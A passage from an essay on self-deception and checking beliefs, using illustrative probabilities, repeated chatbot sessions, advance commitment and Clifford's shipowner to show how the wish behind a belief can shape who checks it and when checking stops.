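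The last check is much more informative, as some made-up figures illustrate. Suppose the chance that he has a real method is 1 in 1,000, a generous estimate. If a fresh session approves 90% of real discoveries and 30% of worthless ones, its approval raises the chance to only about 3 in 1,000. If a real method would pass the friend's test 90% of the time and a worthless one would pass once in a million, passing raises the chance to 99.9%, and failing lowers it to about 1 in 10,000.

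### Who decides to check

These checks don't help someone who never asks for them. Clifford's shipowner could have hired a surveyor, but he persuaded himself that he didn't need one. A person under an illusion usually decides whether to check it, whom to believe and when to stop, so the wish that shaped the belief can affect those decisions too.

It is easy to stop checking at the wrong time. Suppose a chatbot independently approves a worthless theory in 30% of sessions. A man who keeps opening new sessions until one approves has an 83% chance of getting approval within five attempts. If he remembers only the last session, he will think an independent check has confirmed his theory.

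He can limit this by deciding beforehand how many sessions to run and counting all the answers. Axt and To cite a study in which committing to criteria in advance eliminated gender bias in a hiring task. The businesswoman could likewise agree in writing with her sister to close the company if sales are below a certain figure in June. She might choose too low a figure or break the agreement, but her sister would have the promise to show her.

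Committing in advance does little good if everyone involved shares the illusion. If the shipowner had learned from his trade to trust any old ship with a good record, the surveyor and the captain had probably learned the same, and each would take the others' approval as confirmation. An insurer who pays for the losses has more reason than they do to count how many such ships sink.
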